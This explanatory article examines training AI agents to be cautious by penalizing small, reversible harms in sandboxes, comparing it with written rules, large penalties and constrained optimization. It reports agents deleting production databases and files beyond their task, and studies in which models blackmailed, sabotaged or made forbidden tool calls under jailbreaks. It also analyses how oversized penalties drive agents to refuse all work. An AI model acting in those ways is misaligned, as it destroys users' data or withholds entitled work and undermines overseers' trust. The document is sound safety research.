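# Teaching AI agents caution through small, reversible harms in training

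## The problem of destructive agents and the proposed remedy

An AI agent is a system, today usually built around a large language model, that pursues a task by taking a series of actions, such as running commands, editing files, querying databases and calling other software. Some of these actions are destructive, meaning that they delete, overwrite or corrupt something the user did not ask to lose. Developers try to prevent such actions with written instructions, limits on what an agent can touch, and training. One proposal for the training is to let an agent cause mild damage inside a copy of a computer system, penalize it for the damage, and then restore the copy. The proposal relies on the agent's learned avoidance of mild damage carrying over to serious damage in real use.

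### The deletion at PocketOS

On Friday 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the live production database of PocketOS, a small company whose software car rental firms use for bookings, payments, customer records and vehicle tracking. The agent was Cursor, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. The fullest account is *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* by the company's founder, Jer Crane, who wrote it while the data was still missing and he was angry with both of his suppliers.

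By his account, the agent was doing a routine job in the staging environment, a test version of the software where developers try changes before customers see them. When a login credential did not match, the agent searched for an API token, a string of characters that works as a key to an online service, and found one in a file unrelated to the task. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains at Railway, the company that hosted its systems, but the token also allowed every other operation. The agent used it to send Railway a single request to delete a volume, a block of cloud storage, which held the production database. Railway's interface required no confirmation, and the deletion took nine seconds.

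Crane wrote that the volume's backups were stored in the volume itself and were deleted with it, and that the newest copy he could restore was three months old. On Saturday, customers arrived to collect their cars, and the rental firms had no record of who they were. Crane spent the day helping the firms rebuild bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation e-mails. The outage lasted more than 30 hours, according to *An AI agent deleted a company's entire database in 9 seconds* (Farrant, 2026). On Monday 27 April, Crane announced that Railway had recovered the data (*Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data*, Tom's Hardware, 2026).

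Railway's account differs in parts. Crane had complained that Railway offered no tokens with narrower access. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Railway employee Mahmoud Abdelwahab wrote that such tokens did exist, but that Railway's steps for creating a token made it easy to end up with one that had full access. He also explained that the deletion had only made the customer's backups look unavailable. Railway keeps off-site copies against fires and hardware failure, whether or not a customer sets up backups. Crane and Abdelwahab agree that nobody told the agent to delete anything.

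When Crane asked the agent for an explanation, it listed the safety rules it had broken, and much of the press coverage called this a confession. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* cautions that such systems generate text from patterns in their training data and in the conversation, which makes the list poor evidence of what led to the deletion. It is better evidence of what the instructions contained, since Crane confirmed that the rules in it matched Cursor's documented wording and his own project's. One rule forbade destructive git commands unless the user explicitly asked for them. Git is a program developers use to track versions of their code, so the rule's wording did not cover a deletion request to a hosting company, although its spirit did.

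Another case followed in July 2026, when Claude Opus 5 mistook a live database for a test one and destroyed it. Backups saved only part of the data, according to Antipov (2026) in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»*. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol also deleted files that month. In September, Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, deleted 48,000 files in just over 100 seconds, according to Fadilpašić (2026) in *'I broke something'*. SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* attributes the deletion to the agent's mishandling of junctions, which are folders that point to other folders. A command that empties a junction can therefore empty the folder it points to. Claude also deleted a developer's 700-gigabyte home directory during a test of deletion safeguards, according to Tom's Hardware's *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing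 deletion safeguards*.

Some such stories are false. In October 2026, Landymore (2026) repeated a Swedish newspaper's report in *AI Agent Blamed for Deleting Entire Upcoming Season of TV Show* that an agent had erased the finished second season of *The Challenge Sverige*. Five days later, Priestley (2026) reported in *No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series* that the broadcaster, TV4, had investigated and found human error, with no AI involved. The true stories don't show how often agents cause such damage, because they cover only the disasters that reached the press, and the number of sessions in which nothing went wrong is unknown.

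### How a penalty changes what an agent does

The proposal uses reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment, which is everything its actions can affect. For a coding agent, this means the files, programs and online services within its reach. At each step, the agent receives information about the current state and chooses an action using its policy, a rule stored in the numerical weights of a neural network. A language model's policy assigns probabilities to what it might write next, and therefore to the commands it might run. One complete attempt at a task is called an episode, or rollout. During or at the end of the episode, a program or a human judge assigns a reward, a number that is higher for better results. A negative reward is called a penalty. Training then adjusts the weights to make episodes with a high total reward more likely.

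Suppose an agent attempts the same staging repair ten times. In six attempts it asks for the right credential and finishes the job. In the other four it deletes a volume, and finishes the job as well. If the trainer pays 1 for a finished job and counts nothing else, all ten attempts score 1. A common family of methods compares each attempt with the average of its group. Here every difference is zero, so training does nothing about the deletions. Now let the trainer subtract 2 for a deletion. The careful attempts still score 1, the destructive ones score −1, and the average is 0.2, which puts the careful attempts 0.8 above it and the destructive ones 1.2 below. Write A for that difference, and π(a|s) for the probability that the policy gives to action a in state s. The update moves the weights in the direction of

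Σ A · ∇ log π(a|s),

summed over all the actions in all the attempts. The term ∇ log π(a|s) is the direction in which a small change of the weights makes the action more probable. A positive A pushes that way and a negative A pushes the opposite way, so after the update the agent deletes volumes a little less often in this situation. Many such updates make the change large.

A trainer might want damage to happen in training because a penalty acts only on what the agent does there. If the agent had never deleted a volume in its ten attempts, the trainer's −2 would have had no effect, and the policy's probability of deleting one in some rarer situation would have stayed roughly the same.

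The problem is that the update does not record why the deletion was bad. It makes deletion less likely in states like the ones that came up, and because the same weights serve every state, it also changes behaviour elsewhere in ways the trainer did not choose. The number −2 does not specify whether the agent should avoid deleting this volume, deleting anything, or deleting when a grader can detect it.

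People who write about such training say that the agent "learns from experience" or "suffers a cost". Experience here means interaction data, the record of states, actions and rewards used to compute the update. The word does not imply that the agent feels anything, and the harm is to files and the people who need them.

### What counts as reversible

Reversible harm is damage that someone can fully repair with a known, modest amount of time, effort and money. Whether a deletion qualifies depends on who can undo it, what that takes, and within what time. In the PocketOS case, the answers depended on how a volume was deleted. A Railway customer who deleted a volume through the website's dashboard could reverse the deletion unaided for 48 hours. A deletion through the API, the channel that programs use, took effect at once, and the customer could not undo it. Railway could restore the data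 from its own copies, but this took about three days, and for at least the first 30 hours it could not tell Crane whether recovery was possible. The repair was eventually complete, but while Crane waited, its burden was neither known nor modest, and recovering the data did not make up for the Saturday people had lost.

An agent cannot wait to see how the story ends. At the moment of acting it has only what it can look up, and in April 2026 Railway's API documentation described this deletion as permanent. A Railway employee repeated as much to another customer, who had lost a volume on 13 April, in the support thread *Postgress volume lost* (2026). By the information on offer, the PocketOS deletion was irreversible, and a careful agent would have had to treat it so. That it turned out otherwise was luck from the agent's side. (The Swedish television season, whoever deleted it, falls somewhere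 in between. The raw footage survives, so editors can cut the season again, but Priestley reports that the work has pushed the premiere into 2027.)

Training changes who can undo a harm, what undoing it takes, and how long that remains possible. In training, the agent works in a sandbox, an isolated copy of a computer system in which its actions are meant to affect nothing outside. The trainer saves a snapshot, a record of the sandbox's full state, and can later return to it by a rollback. This takes some computing time and has no deadline. The agent usually cannot undo the damage itself, and often the only user is a simulated one. In the proposal, a "reversible" harm is normally one that the trainer can reverse, so a study in which the agent can do so tests something else.

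### The proposal and its rivals

Abdelwahab argues that agents have "no real sense of blast radius", that is, of how far the damage from an action will spread. A person knows that production and staging are different things even when the software treats them alike, he writes, and a person who notices a mistake stops and asks for help, where an agent tends to carry on and sometimes makes matters worse. Railway had an interest in saying so that week. Still, this is the gap that the proposal is meant to close, and it would do so in five steps:

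1. The agent acts. In a sandbox, say, it has the task of freeing disk space.
2. Mild damage occurs. The agent deletes an old-looking folder that held the only copy of somebody's notes.
3. The agent meets the consequence. A grader compares the sandbox with the snapshot and subtracts from the reward, or a later part of the task needs the notes and fails.
4. The trainer updates the policy, so that deleting without a check becomes less probable.
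5. The trainer restores the environment, and the next episode starts with the notes back in place.

The rollback in the last step restores the files but keeps the updated weights, so the model is supposed to retain what it learned from the damage.

The lesson should teach caution, which means checking, asking, backing up or choosing a milder action when an action might do damage, while still completing the task. At PocketOS, the agent only needed to ask Crane about the credential or look up which environments used the volume. The opposite failure is overcaution, which means refusing, stalling or asking permission when the action is safe and wanted. An agent that asked for approval of every edit in a staging environment would have deleted nothing, but it would also have been of little use to Crane.

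The proposal has two alternatives. The first is written rules, which a developer places in the agent's instructions or builds into its training. Rules take little effort to write, anyone can read them, and they can forbid a harm that no trainer has ever simulated. However, PocketOS had such rules, and they did not prevent the deletion. The second alternative keeps reinforcement learning but reserves a very large penalty for catastrophes, so that the penalty matches the severity of the harm. This approach has the limit described above, because the agent has to cause a catastrophe, at least a simulated one, before the penalty can change its behavior. Mild harms are easy to stage and frequent enough to learn from, but the proposal has to assume that an agent that learns to avoid small harms will also avoid large ones. Written rules don't require this assumption because they can forbid large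 harms explicitly.

Limiting what the agent could do would have been an easier remedy at PocketOS than any of the three. A token that gave access only to domain settings would have stopped the deletion whatever the agent's policy, and so would a confirmation step that an agent cannot complete by itself, which Crane demanded. Railway has since extended its 48-hour delay to deletions through the API. The argument for training agents in caution is strongest where such limits are missing, or where the job requires the power to delete, such as cleaning up storage.

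### Three tests of durable caution

A drop in destructive actions at the end of training is easy to measure, but it is weak evidence of durable caution. For this proposal, caution counts as durable if it passes three further tests.

A model that has learned to check before deleting may lose that caution in later training. Developers rarely stop after one round, and the next may be a long course of training on programming speed. Neural networks are prone to catastrophic forgetting, the loss of something learned when training continues on other data. Counting destructive actions before and after the additional training would show whether the caution survives.

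*It extends to harms not seen in training*, which may be larger than the practice harms or different in kind. PocketOS's volume was emptied by a web request to a hosting company, and that request looks nothing like the command that deletes a file from a disk. An agent penalized thousands of times for carelessly deleting files might still have sent it.

One test is whether the agent stays cautious when damage can't be undone. All damage in the sandbox is reversible, so an agent may have learned to be careful only there, or only about things that someone will restore. This is the hardest of the tests to run, since no responsible tester will destroy something irreplaceable to get a result. Testers can instead give the agent every sign that the damage would be permanent while keeping a hidden copy.

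An agent that refuses every task gets a perfect score on all three tests, so a result on any of them is meaningful only alongside a measure of how much of the requested work the agent still completes.

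## The rivals: written rules and very large penalties

Written rules and very large penalties would both be simpler than staging small accidents, and the arguments for both are stronger than the PocketOS case suggests.

### Rules and the reasons for them

A model reads the rules in an agent's instructions at the start of a session, without any change to its weights. Developers can also build a rule into the weights in several ways. In supervised fine-tuning, they collect transcripts in which an assistant follows the rule and train the model to make each word of them more probable. In reinforcement learning, a grader scores the model's behavior against the written rule. In synthetic document fine-tuning, developers train the model on articles and stories about how AI systems like it behave, much as they first trained it on web text.

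Anthropic combines these methods to train its Claude models on a long document of values. In *Claude's Constitution*, Askell and Carlsmith grant that firm rules are predictable, make violations easy to spot and are harder to talk a model out of. They keep absolute prohibitions for a few extreme harms, such as helping someone build a weapon that could kill large numbers of people. Elsewhere they prefer judgment, because a rule can misfire in a case its writers did not foresee, and because training on a narrow rule can teach a model a broader habit. For example, a model trained to recommend professional help whenever a conversation turns emotional, even when that does the person no good, might learn to protect itself from blame in other situations too. Careless deletion is left to judgment rather than absolutely prohibited. Askell and Carlsmith warn against severe or irreversible harm in agentic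 tasks, but also against asking more questions than a simple task needs.

Rules can also conflict with each other. In *Stress-testing model specs reveals character differences among language models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) generated over 300,000 queries that put the principles in developers' written guidelines in conflict, and found thousands of contradictions and ambiguities. A similar conflict arises when a user asks an agent to clear out a disk and not to bother her with questions. An agent that knows only the rules has no way to resolve it, but one that has learned what the rules are for might be able to.

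The best evidence that reasons help comes from Anthropic's *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), which measured how often a model would blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime to reach its goal in simulations. Claude Sonnet 4 did so in 22% of runs. Training it on about 10,000 transcripts of very similar situations, selected for the assistant's good behaviour, reduced the rate only to 15%. The researchers then generated new transcripts with an extra instruction in the prompt, for example to think carefully about the role of AI agents and to work openly within established rules, and removed the instruction before training. The assistant behaved no better in these transcripts than in the first set, but it now tended to explain its actions by its values. After training on the new transcripts, the model did so in about 3% of runs.

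In a different set of transcripts, a user faces the ethical dilemma and the assistant only gives advice, so it has no tools and nothing to gain. Training on three million tokens (words or parts of words) of this advice lowered the rate to roughly 1%, about as low as 85 million tokens of the bait scenarios had. Claude drafted the advice and then rewrote it with the relevant part of the constitution at hand. Without the rewriting, the rate was 19%.

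In another experiment, they trained a model on documents about the constitution together with stories about well-behaved AIs, and its blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%. The gains from the constitution documents survived later reinforcement learning, but that training also aimed at harmlessness, so it was a weak test of whether they would last. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, a shorter account of the work, reports a blackmail rate of up to 96% for Claude Opus 4 and zero for every Claude model since Haiku 4.5.

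These results are a problem for the mild-harm proposal, which also relies on an agent applying what it learns from practice cases to other situations. Kutasov and colleagues mostly used supervised fine-tuning, but they report similar effects from reinforcement learning on the same scenarios. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which trained on the bait scenarios, almost stopped blackmailing, but in unfamiliar situations it still misbehaved far more often than Opus 4.5, which had the broader training. An agent penalized for deleting files in a sandbox might improve in the same narrow way.

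It is less certain how much of the gain came from the reasons. Rewriting a response changes its quality in many ways, and the researchers say they lack a full explanation of why their methods work. The broader training also has gaps. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) reports a search for new simulated situations that would provoke misconduct. In one, five recent Claude models interfered with a project without authorization in 2 to 13 of 20 runs.

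### Refusing in words and acting with tools

A model can learn a rule in conversation and still break it when it issues commands. In *Mind the GAP*, Cartagena and Teixeira (2026) gave six models simulated tools in six fields, including drug trials, finance and server administration. They asked the models to do things they should not, such as pull up patient records, often using a jailbreak, a prompt written to get around a model's safety training. One program checked every tool call against a list of forbidden actions, and another checked whether the model's final message was a refusal. The researchers also varied the standing instructions, which were neutral, told the model to verify that an action was authorized before calling any tool, or encouraged it to use tools freely.

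The safety wording helped all six models. GPT-5.2 avoided forbidden calls in 31% of runs with neutral instructions and in 73% with the safety wording. Claude Sonnet 4.5 went from 80% to 95%, and DeepSeek V3.2 from 21% to 38%. So written rules do change actions, even when they appear only in the prompt. But in 219 of the runs with the safety wording, about one in twenty, the model refused in its final message after attempting the forbidden call. Under the instructions that encouraged tool use, GPT-5.2 refused in 266 runs but had attempted a forbidden call in 211 of them.

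Cartagena and Teixeira acknowledge that some of these models may have looked at the data and then decided not to pass it on. A late refusal still limits the damage when the harm is leaking patient records, but not when it is a deletion. The percentages also overstate caution, because a model that calls no tools counts as safe. With neutral instructions, Claude called none in 74% of runs. In runs with at least one tool call, each of the six models avoided forbidden calls only 11% to 24% of the time.

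One of Claude's runs resembles the PocketOS agent's list of broken rules. Claude identified the prompt as a jailbreak and resolved to respect access controls. It then requested four live passwords and keys, reasoning that the access controls would decide whether the user was allowed to have them. By a rough keyword count, Claude acknowledged the risk and went ahead in 87% of its unsafe runs. Cartagena and Teixeira hypothesize that safety training has mostly shaped the text models write, and that models choose tool calls through a partly separate process, though their experiment cannot show how the models work internally. Their hypothesis fits a finding from Kutasov and colleagues, who report that Claude 4's harmlessness training consisted almost entirely of conversations without tools. When they added tool descriptions to such conversations, Claude improved faster on the bait scenarios, even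 though the tools were of no use for the task.

*Mind the GAP* does not refute *Teaching Claude Why*, because Anthropic has applied the newer methods only since Opus 4.5, and Sonnet 4.5 came before that. But Opus 4.6, which deleted PocketOS's database, came after the change. A model can learn every reason for respecting people's data and still be wrong about which data it is touching. According to Tom's Hardware's *Claude Opus 5 mistakenly deletes dev's entire profile directory during routine backup*, the model mistook a user's home directory for a temporary copy and wiped it. Nothing in that story suggests the model faced a moral choice like those in the bait scenarios. It needed a habit of checking what a folder was before emptying it.

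Cartagena and Teixeira suggest training on tool calls directly and letting the program that checks those calls supply the reward. A written rule then becomes a penalty on actions, and the trainer has to decide how large the penalty should be.

### A limit on expected harm

One way to avoid guessing the size is to set a limit on harm instead. The standard mathematical description of an agent's task is a Markov decision process, which consists of states, actions, the probability of each next state given the present state and action, and a reward. A constrained Markov decision process adds a cost for harmful steps and a limit d on the average cost per episode. Write J_R(π) for the expected total reward of an episode under policy π, and J_C(π) for its expected total cost. The problem is to

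maximize J_R(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ d.

A common way to solve it is to turn the limit into a penalty that adjusts itself. The trainer has the agent maximize

J_R(π) − λ · (J_C(π) − d),

where λ, called the Lagrange multiplier, is the price of one unit of cost and cannot be negative. After each batch of episodes the trainer updates the price:

λ ← max(0, λ + β · (measured cost − d)),

with β a small step size. Suppose careless deletions have a cost of 1 each and happen in one episode out of 50, and the trainer will tolerate one in 200. The measured cost of 0.02 is above the limit of 0.005, so λ rises, batch after batch, until deletions are rare enough. If the agent becomes more careful than the limit requires, λ falls and finished work counts for more again. This gives the method some built-in protection against overcaution, which a fixed penalty lacks.

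However, the method depends on the measured cost. Suppose a catastrophe happens once in 50,000 episodes and the trainer will tolerate one in a million. The agent is twenty times over the limit, but most batches of 10,000 episodes contain no catastrophe. In those batches the measured cost is zero, so λ stays at zero or falls toward it. Setting the limit to zero doesn't help either, because if every way of doing the job carries some small risk, the agent can meet that limit only by doing nothing.

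### The arithmetic of a rare penalty

A designer can choose fixed penalties so that this catastrophe and a mild harm that happens once in 50 episodes have the same expected penalty per episode.

| | Catastrophe | Mild harm |
|---|---|---|
| Probability per episode | 1 in 50,000 | 1 in 50 |
| Penalty | 50,000 | 50 |
| Expected cost per episode | 1 | 1 |
| Expected number in 10,000 episodes | 0.2 | 200 |
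| Chance of at least one in 10,000 episodes | about 18% | practically 100% |
| Standard deviation of the cost per episode | about 224 | about 7 |

The 18% is 1 − (1 − 1/50,000)^10,000. The standard deviation, which measures how widely the cost varies from one episode to the next, is the penalty times √(p(1 − p)), where p is the probability of the harm. Averaging over 10,000 episodes divides it by 100. Both harms have a true average cost of 1, but the standard deviation of the trainer's estimate is 0.07 for the mild harm and 2.24 for the catastrophe. The catastrophe estimate is never close to 1, because it is 0 if no catastrophe occurred, 5 if one did, and 10 if two did. To estimate the catastrophe's cost as precisely as the mild harm's, the trainer would need about a thousand times as many episodes, or ten million.

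When the catastrophe does occur, the update is large and poorly targeted. Suppose all ten attempts in a group finish the job, but one causes a catastrophe. Nine score 1 and the tenth scores −49,999, so the average is −4,999. The update pushes against everything the tenth attempt did, including harmless steps, with a weight of 45,000, and toward everything the other nine did, good or bad, with a weight of 5,000 each. With 200 mild accidents, such coincidences largely cancel out, leaving the effect of careless deletion.

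A widely used way to limit such jumps is to divide each difference by the standard deviation of the group, here 15,000. The weights become −3 for the catastrophic attempt and about +0.33 for each of the others. This brings the updates to a reasonable size, but a penalty of 50 would have given exactly the same weights, so the information that this harm was a thousand times worse is lost.

A penalty large enough to change an agent's behavior can also make inaction its best policy. Suppose a finished job scores 1 and a refusal scores 0. Checking first takes time and effort, which lowers the score by 0.1, but it cuts the chance of catastrophe from 1 in 50,000 to 1 in 500,000. Checking improves the expected score only if the penalty for a catastrophe is above about 5,600, and careful work beats refusal only if the penalty is below 450,000. With a penalty of a million, careful work has an expected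 score of 0.9 − 2 = −1.1, so the agent does best by refusing every job. That is the right policy if the catastrophe really is as bad as losing a million finished jobs, but a trainer who picked a million only to show that the harm was serious has accidentally made the agent useless.

The agent can also get stuck refusing every task at a penalty inside that range. At a penalty of 100,000, careful work scores 0.7, careless work −1 and refusal 0. An agent that has not yet learned to check can avoid the penalty by refusing, but once it refuses everything, it no longer makes the attempts it could learn from.

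Catastrophes are rare, but a defender of large penalties can give the good answer that trainers can simulate them. A trainer can put a simulated production database within the agent's reach in every episode and restore it as easily as a folder of notes. The harm then becomes frequent, and the large-penalty approach comes close to the mild-harm proposal with a bigger simulated loss. This approach covers only catastrophes that someone has thought of and can simulate convincingly.

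### A penalty the agent never meets

In *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, Ebtekar and Cohen (2026) prove that an agent can become cautious about a terrible outcome it has never experienced, as long as it believes the outcome is possible.

Their agent is a variant of AIXI, a theoretical agent that considers every environment a computer program could simulate, gives shorter programs more weight, and chooses the actions with the highest expected reward. The real rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent's beliefs allow for rewards as low as −L, where L is a large number. After a long run of good rewards, the agent has little to gain from anything unfamiliar and a great deal to lose. Let q be the probability it gives to receiving −L at every step from now on. The value it expects from the future, as a discounted average, is at most

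(1 − q) · 1 + q · (−L) = 1 − (L + 1) · q.

This falls to −1 or below when q is at least 2/(L + 1). With L = 999, a suspicion of 1 in 500 is enough.

The suspicion arises because the agent considers a wide range of programs, including some that match everything it has seen so far but give a reward of −L forever once a certain event happens. If the event has never happened, the agent has no evidence against those programs, and it gives them more weight the simpler the event is to describe.

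When the expected value drops to −1, the agent hands control to a mentor, a trusted human or AI policy, for that step. Mentors also take over at random moments, so the agent can learn from them without exploring by itself. At step t, a random takeover begins with probability t^(−1/3) and lasts ln t / (6(1 − γ)) steps, where γ, a number below 1, sets the weight the agent gives later rewards. The mentors' share of the steps shrinks toward zero, but slowly. With γ = 0.99, a takeover has a 1% chance of starting at the millionth step and would last about 230 steps, so mentors would still be in control roughly 70% of the time.

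Ebtekar and Cohen prove two main results. On capability, the agent comes close to its best mentor or does better, except on a share of steps that shrinks toward zero. On safety, let E be any event that a program can recognize, and K(E) the length in bits of the shortest such program. There is a constant C such that if

L ≥ 2^(K(E) + C),

the agent never causes E by its own choice until a mentor has caused it. So if E is a catastrophe that no mentor would ever cause, the agent will not cause it either. The mentors need not recognize every catastrophe, as a human who vets each action would have to. They only need to know something safe to do.

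The proof assumes that the true environment is among those the agent considers, that real rewards never fall below 0, and that a safe mentor is always available. The required L doubles with each additional bit in the event's description. A description of a hundred bits, or about a dozen typed characters, already requires an L above 10^30, before counting C. Ebtekar and Cohen's upper limit on the number of safety handovers grows in proportion to L, so with an L that large the limit is too high to be of much use.

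The protection also weakens with precedent. If mentors delete volumes whenever a customer asks, deletion is no longer new. The agent must then be kept from deleting a volume that someone still needs, and a program that recognizes this event would be far longer. Because the agent treats all novelty as dangerous, it also avoids harmless new actions, including any success that its mentors could not have achieved. Ebtekar and Cohen also warn that it might build a successor without the handcuffs, which a mentor might be unable to stop.

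No computer can run the agent exactly. Ebtekar and Cohen hope that neural networks approximate this kind of reasoning well enough for developers to adapt the idea, but they report no experiments. An ordinarily trained language-model agent has no explicit list of possible worlds to which a developer could add a −L, and a penalty it never receives doesn't change its weights.

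## Training environments in which damage can be undone

The mild-harm proposal requires an environment where an agent can cause damage thousands of times and have it undone each time. Engineers built most of the technology for this to deal with other problems, such as crashed machines and slow training runs. It works well for restoring deleted files but poorly for reversing anything that leaves the computer.

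### Containers, layers and transactions

Coding agents often train in containers, which are groups of programs that the operating system isolates from the rest of the machine. The programs have their own files and can't detect what runs outside, so a command to wipe the disk erases only what the container can reach. A virtual machine goes further and imitates a whole computer with its own operating system.

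A container starts from an image, a read-only package of programs and files. Copying the whole image for every episode would be slow, so the file system uses copy-on-write. It leaves the image unchanged and puts an empty writable layer on top. When the agent edits a file, the system copies it into the top layer and changes the copy. When the agent deletes a file, the system puts a marker in the top layer that hides the original. A deleted folder is therefore still in the image, and the trainer can restore it by discarding the top layer. To save a snapshot halfway through an episode, the trainer freezes the top layer and adds a new empty one above it.

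A database transaction is a group of changes that take effect together when a program commits them. The program can cancel them all with a rollback before it commits them, but not afterwards. Waghmare and Sufi (2026) tested SQLite, a small database program, in *Can You Undo It?* and found that a common tool for agents commits each change before it returns a result, so a later rollback command had no open transaction to cancel. A trainer therefore has to save the database along with everything else, including whatever the database program holds in memory at that moment.

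### What a snapshot has to hold

Zhou, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Belayer*, define a consistent snapshot after the agent's k-th action as

P_k = (L_k, F_k, R_k).

L_k is the agent's text context, meaning the task, its own messages and the results it has received. F_k is the state of the files, and R_k is the state of the running programs, including their memory. All three must come from the same moment.

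If the agent deletes a folder and the trainer restores only the files, the agent's text context still contains the delete command and its result, so the agent carries on as if the folder were gone. If the trainer also restores the text but not the state of the running programs, a program that had detected the deletion may still report the folder as missing. In both cases, the agent is in a situation that no sequence of its actions could have produced, and the next update trains it on that situation.

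Each of the usual tools saves only part of the state. A log of the conversation holds L_k. Git holds some of F_k, but it misses installed packages and any file that nobody has added to it. A copy-on-write layer holds the container's file changes, and a Linux tool called CRIU can write running programs to disk. The Belayer system combines these tools. It waits for an action to finish, freezes the container, saves the files and programs, and links both to the matching text. It never uses a half-finished snapshot. To restore a snapshot, it builds a new container, puts back the files, and then restarts the programs. Zhou and colleagues interrupted test runs at 593 random moments. Every run still ended in the same state as an uninterrupted one, although 63 had to start over because no snapshot was ready.

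Belayer was built to recover from crashes. In one example, a container was deliberately made to run out of memory, and the model received the error message as an ordinary result and mistook it for part of the bug it was supposed to fix. A trainer using damage to teach caution could make a similar mistake and penalize an agent for files that a faulty machine had lost.

*SPROUT* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) avoids part of the problem by forbidding background programs. Nothing the agent started is still running when its turn ends, so the system saves only the disk and the text. This is simpler, but it rules out some destructive actions a trainer might want to include, such as stopping a live server or somebody's overnight calculation.

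Because L_k goes back too, the agent has no memory of the damage in its next attempt. The trainer's own log still contains the whole episode, and the trainer computes the update from that. (Some agents also keep notes that survive a rollback, which is another way to store the lesson.)

### What snapshots cost

Saving everything after every action can be expensive. In one test by Zhou and colleagues, snapshots took about seven seconds each on a solid-state drive and almost 40 on a hard disk. Much of that time passes while the model is writing its next message and the container is idle anyway. Even so, compared with a run that had no failures and no snapshots, the run took 12.5% longer on the solid-state drive and nearly four times as long on the hard disk. Belayer therefore saves a snapshot only when

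p · C ≥ O,

where p is the chance of a failure in a step, C is the time it would take to redo the work since the last snapshot, and O is the delay the new snapshot is likely to cause. With this rule, the increase fell to 2.1% and 21.6%.

Dong, Du and colleagues (2026), in *DeltaBox*, cut the time needed to save and restore an agent's environment to milliseconds. An average step in their coding tasks changed only about 0.005% of the file data and 12% of the programs' memory, so their system records only the changes. It also keeps a frozen duplicate of the agent's process, which shares memory with the original until one of them writes to it. Saving takes 10.83 milliseconds and happens entirely while the model is writing. Restoring takes 1.86 milliseconds, compared with 0.4 to 14 seconds for the other systems they tested. DeltaBox can start 64 copies from one frozen state, taking no more than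 about five milliseconds each, which suits training methods that compare many attempts at the same task.

However, these copies share one virtual machine, and DeltaBox does not save files outside the task's own folder. That is acceptable for fixing bugs, but in training on damage, an agent that wiped a system folder could ruin the other attempts too, and a rollback would not repair it. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) found harm outside the project folder in 42% of the cases it collected from public reports. Training on realistic accidents therefore requires snapshots of the entire disk, like those Liu and colleagues take.

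### One episode from start to finish

A user's disk is almost full. She asks the agent to free 10 gigabytes and then help her colleague Ravi finish a report. A second language model plays Ravi, and the trainer has told it to ask for certain files at certain points. The trainer saves a snapshot, P_0, before the agent starts work.

The agent's first action lists the largest folders. Its second empties a 4-gigabyte cache of downloaded packages, which is harmless because anyone can download them again. Its third deletes the only copy of a 7-gigabyte folder of interview recordings, which nobody has opened for two years. The agent says that the disk has enough space and turns to the report. After the tenth action, Ravi writes that he needs a quotation from one of the interviews. The agent searches the disk, finds nothing and can't finish the report. The episode ends after 14 actions.

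The grader now compares the disk with P_0. It gives 1 point for the free space, 0 for the unfinished report and −2 for the lost recordings, for a total of −1. In a more careful attempt, the agent asks Ravi about the folder, leaves it alone and deletes some old installation files instead. That attempt earns 1 point for each of the two tasks and loses 0.1 for the extra time, for a total of 1.9. The trainer updates the policy, discards the writable layer, which restores the recordings, and starts again.

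If five of ten attempts are careless and five are careful, the average reward is 0.45. The update then makes the careless attempts less likely and the careful ones more likely, with a weight of 1.45 in both cases.

Suppose the trainer restores the folder immediately after the deletion. Ravi finds his recordings, the agent finishes the report, and the grader finds nothing missing. The careless attempts score 2 and the careful ones still score 1.9, so the update favors deleting without asking. Dividing by the group's standard deviation turns this small difference into weights of +1 for the careless attempts and −1 for the careful ones. Restoring the folder at the end gives weights of the same size with the signs reversed, so restoring it early would encourage carelessness as strongly as restoring it late discourages it.

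So the loss has to affect the score before the trainer undoes it. Ravi's message isn't strictly necessary for this, since the grader can detect that the folder is missing without him. But the message lets the agent practice responding to an accident, such as by admitting it instead of inventing a quotation.

A delayed penalty is also harder to learn from. The update gives all 14 actions in the careless attempt the same weight of −1.45, although only the third did any harm. This evens out over many attempts, because careful attempts also list folders and empty caches. But if Ravi asks for the recordings only after 300 actions, many more harmless actions are penalized with the harmful one, and the report may have failed for some other reason by then. Discounting later rewards by 1% per action would also shrink the penalty from 2 to about 0.1. If Ravi needs the recordings a month after the episode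 ends, his request can't affect the score.

Snapshots can help the trainer find the harmful step. The trainer returns to each saved state, lets the agent continue several times, and compares the average scores. From the snapshot after the second action, half of the continuations delete the recordings, so the average is 0.45. From the snapshot after the third action, every continuation ends at −1. The trainer can therefore attribute the drop of 1.45 to the deletion, however long Ravi takes to ask.

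Doing this for every action would take many continuations. Liu and colleagues instead have the agent read its failed attempts together with the test results and choose where to resume, though its choice is only a guess about where recovery is possible. Even so, their training raised scores on three coding benchmarks by an average of 13.9 points more than the standard method, which compares complete attempts, and each training step took 39.5% less time. Their goal was to complete software tasks, so the result supports branching as a way to learn from one bad step in a long attempt, but its effect on how careful agents are is untested.

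### Files, payments, messages and leaks

A deleted folder is one of the easier kinds of damage to undo. Waghmare and Sufi set three conditions for restoring something exactly: someone recorded the earlier state in full, whoever restores it needs no other person's help, and no outsider has seen or acted on the change. They sort actions into five classes by how far these conditions hold. The last column of the table below adds what a trainer can do with each class.

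| Class | What recovery takes | Example | In training |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing | Listing a folder | Real |
| R1, restorable | Writing back a saved state | A private file with a saved copy | Real |
| R2, compensable | A further action at a known, limited cost | A payment that the seller refunds | Simulated payment service |
| R3, hard to recover | A human, an outside process or open-ended effort | A lost login | Real inside the sandbox, otherwise simulated |
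| R4, irreversible | No action is enough | A message sent to a customer, leaked data | Simulated recipients and invented secrets |

A refund returns the money, but the customer may have missed a rent payment in the meantime. Waghmare and Sufi therefore warn that having a refund command does not prove that a payment belongs in R2. Deleting a sent message or leaked data doesn't make people forget what they read, and the victim of a leak may not know who read it.

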